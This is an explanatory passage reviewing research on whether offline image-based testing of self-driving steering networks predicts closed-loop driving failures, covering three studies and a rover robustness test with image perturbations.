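*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two levels directly. It extended an earlier conference study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), with a third steering network and more scenarios. All three networks came from the Udacity contest, and one, Chauffeur, was among those tested with DeepTest.

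The researchers generated 90 scenarios in a driving simulator, with varied roads, weather and traffic, and tested each network in two ways:

- In *offline testing*, the network received recorded images from a drive along the correct path. It failed if its steering angle was wrong by 2.5 degrees or more on average.
- In *online* or *closed-loop testing*, the network steered the simulated car, so each steering angle affected the next image. It failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane.

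| Network | Offline failures that were also driving failures | Driving failures that offline testing missed |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 36 of 37 | 40 of 76 |
| Chauffeur | 15 of 15 | 57 of 72 |
| Komanda | 23 of 24 | 53 of 76 |

An offline failure almost always came with a driving failure, but the networks failed in 83% of all the closed-loop tests, so most scenarios picked at random would also have ended in failure. The more informative result is that offline testing passed 150 of the 224 drives (67%) in which the car strayed too far.

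Ul Haq and colleagues attribute these misses to errors that build up over time. A slightly wrong angle moves the car a little to one side. The next image shows the road from that new position, and another small error moves the car farther. In one scenario, the network's error on the recorded images never exceeded one degree, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. The recorded images cannot reveal this drift, because the car that produced them stayed on course regardless of the network's output.

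The limit of 2.5 degrees may have contributed to the misses. The researchers chose it as the error that would move a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct for a car pointing 2.5 degrees in the wrong direction. But if the front wheels are turned 2.5 degrees too far throughout, the car's path curves, and a typical car ends up about four metres to the side. The researchers report that halving the limit changes the counts but not the conclusion.

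They also looked for conditions in which offline testing would be enough, since a closed-loop test took up to half an hour of computing. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, no rule predicted agreement between the two methods with more than 71% accuracy. The rules also differed between networks. On curved roads, the two methods disagreed in 95% of the scenarios for Autumn but agreed in 55% for Chauffeur. A developer therefore cannot use a rule learned from one network to skip closed-loop tests of another.

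### The last three seconds before a failure

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the earlier conference study and disputed its explanation. They argue that averaging the error over a whole drive can hide a short period of very bad steering. A network that steers well for 57 seconds and is then wrong by 20 degrees for three seconds has an average error of only one degree. They also point out that the recorded images came from a drive along a different path, so those images do not show what the network's camera filmed just before the network failed.

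Their experiment used Autumn and Chauffeur on a small track, both in simulation and with a toy-sized radio-controlled car. For each network in each setting, they made 18 drives fail by adding image corruptions such as fog and noise, and compared these with 18 normal cases. They examined only the three seconds before the car left the track. As the correct steering angle for each image, they used the angle a human driver had chosen in the most similar training image.

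| Network and setting | Agreement between image errors and driving | Driving failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, simulated | 94% | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 100% | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Autumn, small car | 83% | 2 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Chauffeur, small car | 86% | 0 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

When they averaged over whole drives instead, as the original study did, the image errors missed 11 of 18 simulated failures for Autumn and 9 of 18 for Chauffeur. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives different percentages.) The choice of frames therefore explains many of the misses.

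Some of the false alarms occurred because the network drove differently from the human without driving badly. In one case it began a left turn a few frames before the human did, which produced a large error on the images, but the car stayed on the track.

Stocco and colleagues conclude that errors on images correspond to failures on the track, and their evidence supports this for images from the failed drive. But a tester has to let the network drive to find out where it fails and to collect images from the positions its mistakes led to. The result therefore does not show that a developer with only recordings of good driving could have predicted the failures. The cases were also easy to separate, since each drive either had no added corruption or had one that made the car leave the track.

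The two studies are compatible. Single images can reveal the bad steering that precedes a failure, but a standard set of recordings may not contain those images. Scoring the worst three-second stretch of each recording instead of the average, and adding images taken from off-centre positions, can reduce the problem, although neither change reproduces how errors build up in a moving car.

Stocco and colleagues also describe a 2018 study in the CARLA simulator, in which Codevilla and colleagues found that a network's steering errors on recorded images do not necessarily correlate with how well it drives. Two networks with similar errors could drive very differently. Choosing better test images and a better error measure strengthened the correlation.

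### From a changed output to a robot off its track

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illarramendi and Arrieta (2026) start with image changes selected because they alter a network's output. They test a small rover that follows a taped track by camera. Each test adds noise to at most ten small circles, which together cover less than 10% of the image. The researchers search for circles that change the steering output a great deal while altering few pixels, then apply the same circles to every frame while the rover drives, like specks of dirt on a lens.

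The share of these changes that sent the simulated rover off its track depended on how the search chose them:

| How the search chose the changes | Median share that caused a driving failure |
|---|---|
| For their effect on one image | 50% |
| For their effect on 51 varied images | 57.5% |
| The same, concentrating on the parts of the image that most affect steering | 70% |

Even the best search found many changes that altered the steering on images but did not make the rover leave the track. The improvement from using 51 images instead of one was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the guided search was significantly better than both alternatives. A change that an attacker or tester optimises for a single image may therefore have little effect as the view shifts, much as Lu and colleagues argued about altered signs in 2017.

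Sohail and colleagues then ran 60 of the changes on the real rover, 30 that had caused a failure in simulation and 30 that had not. They compared each real result with both simulated runs of the same change. The real rover failed 95% of the time when the simulation predicted a failure, but it also failed in 28 of the 59 comparisons (47%) where the simulation predicted a safe drive.

Part of this gap may come from the tracks. The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one had tighter turns that left less room to recover. Each change was also tested only once on the real rover. A fairer test of the simulator would use the same track shape in both settings and repeat the real drives. Until someone does this, it makes sense to try a change on the real rover if it causes a failure in simulation, but passing in simulation is a poor reason to skip the real test.
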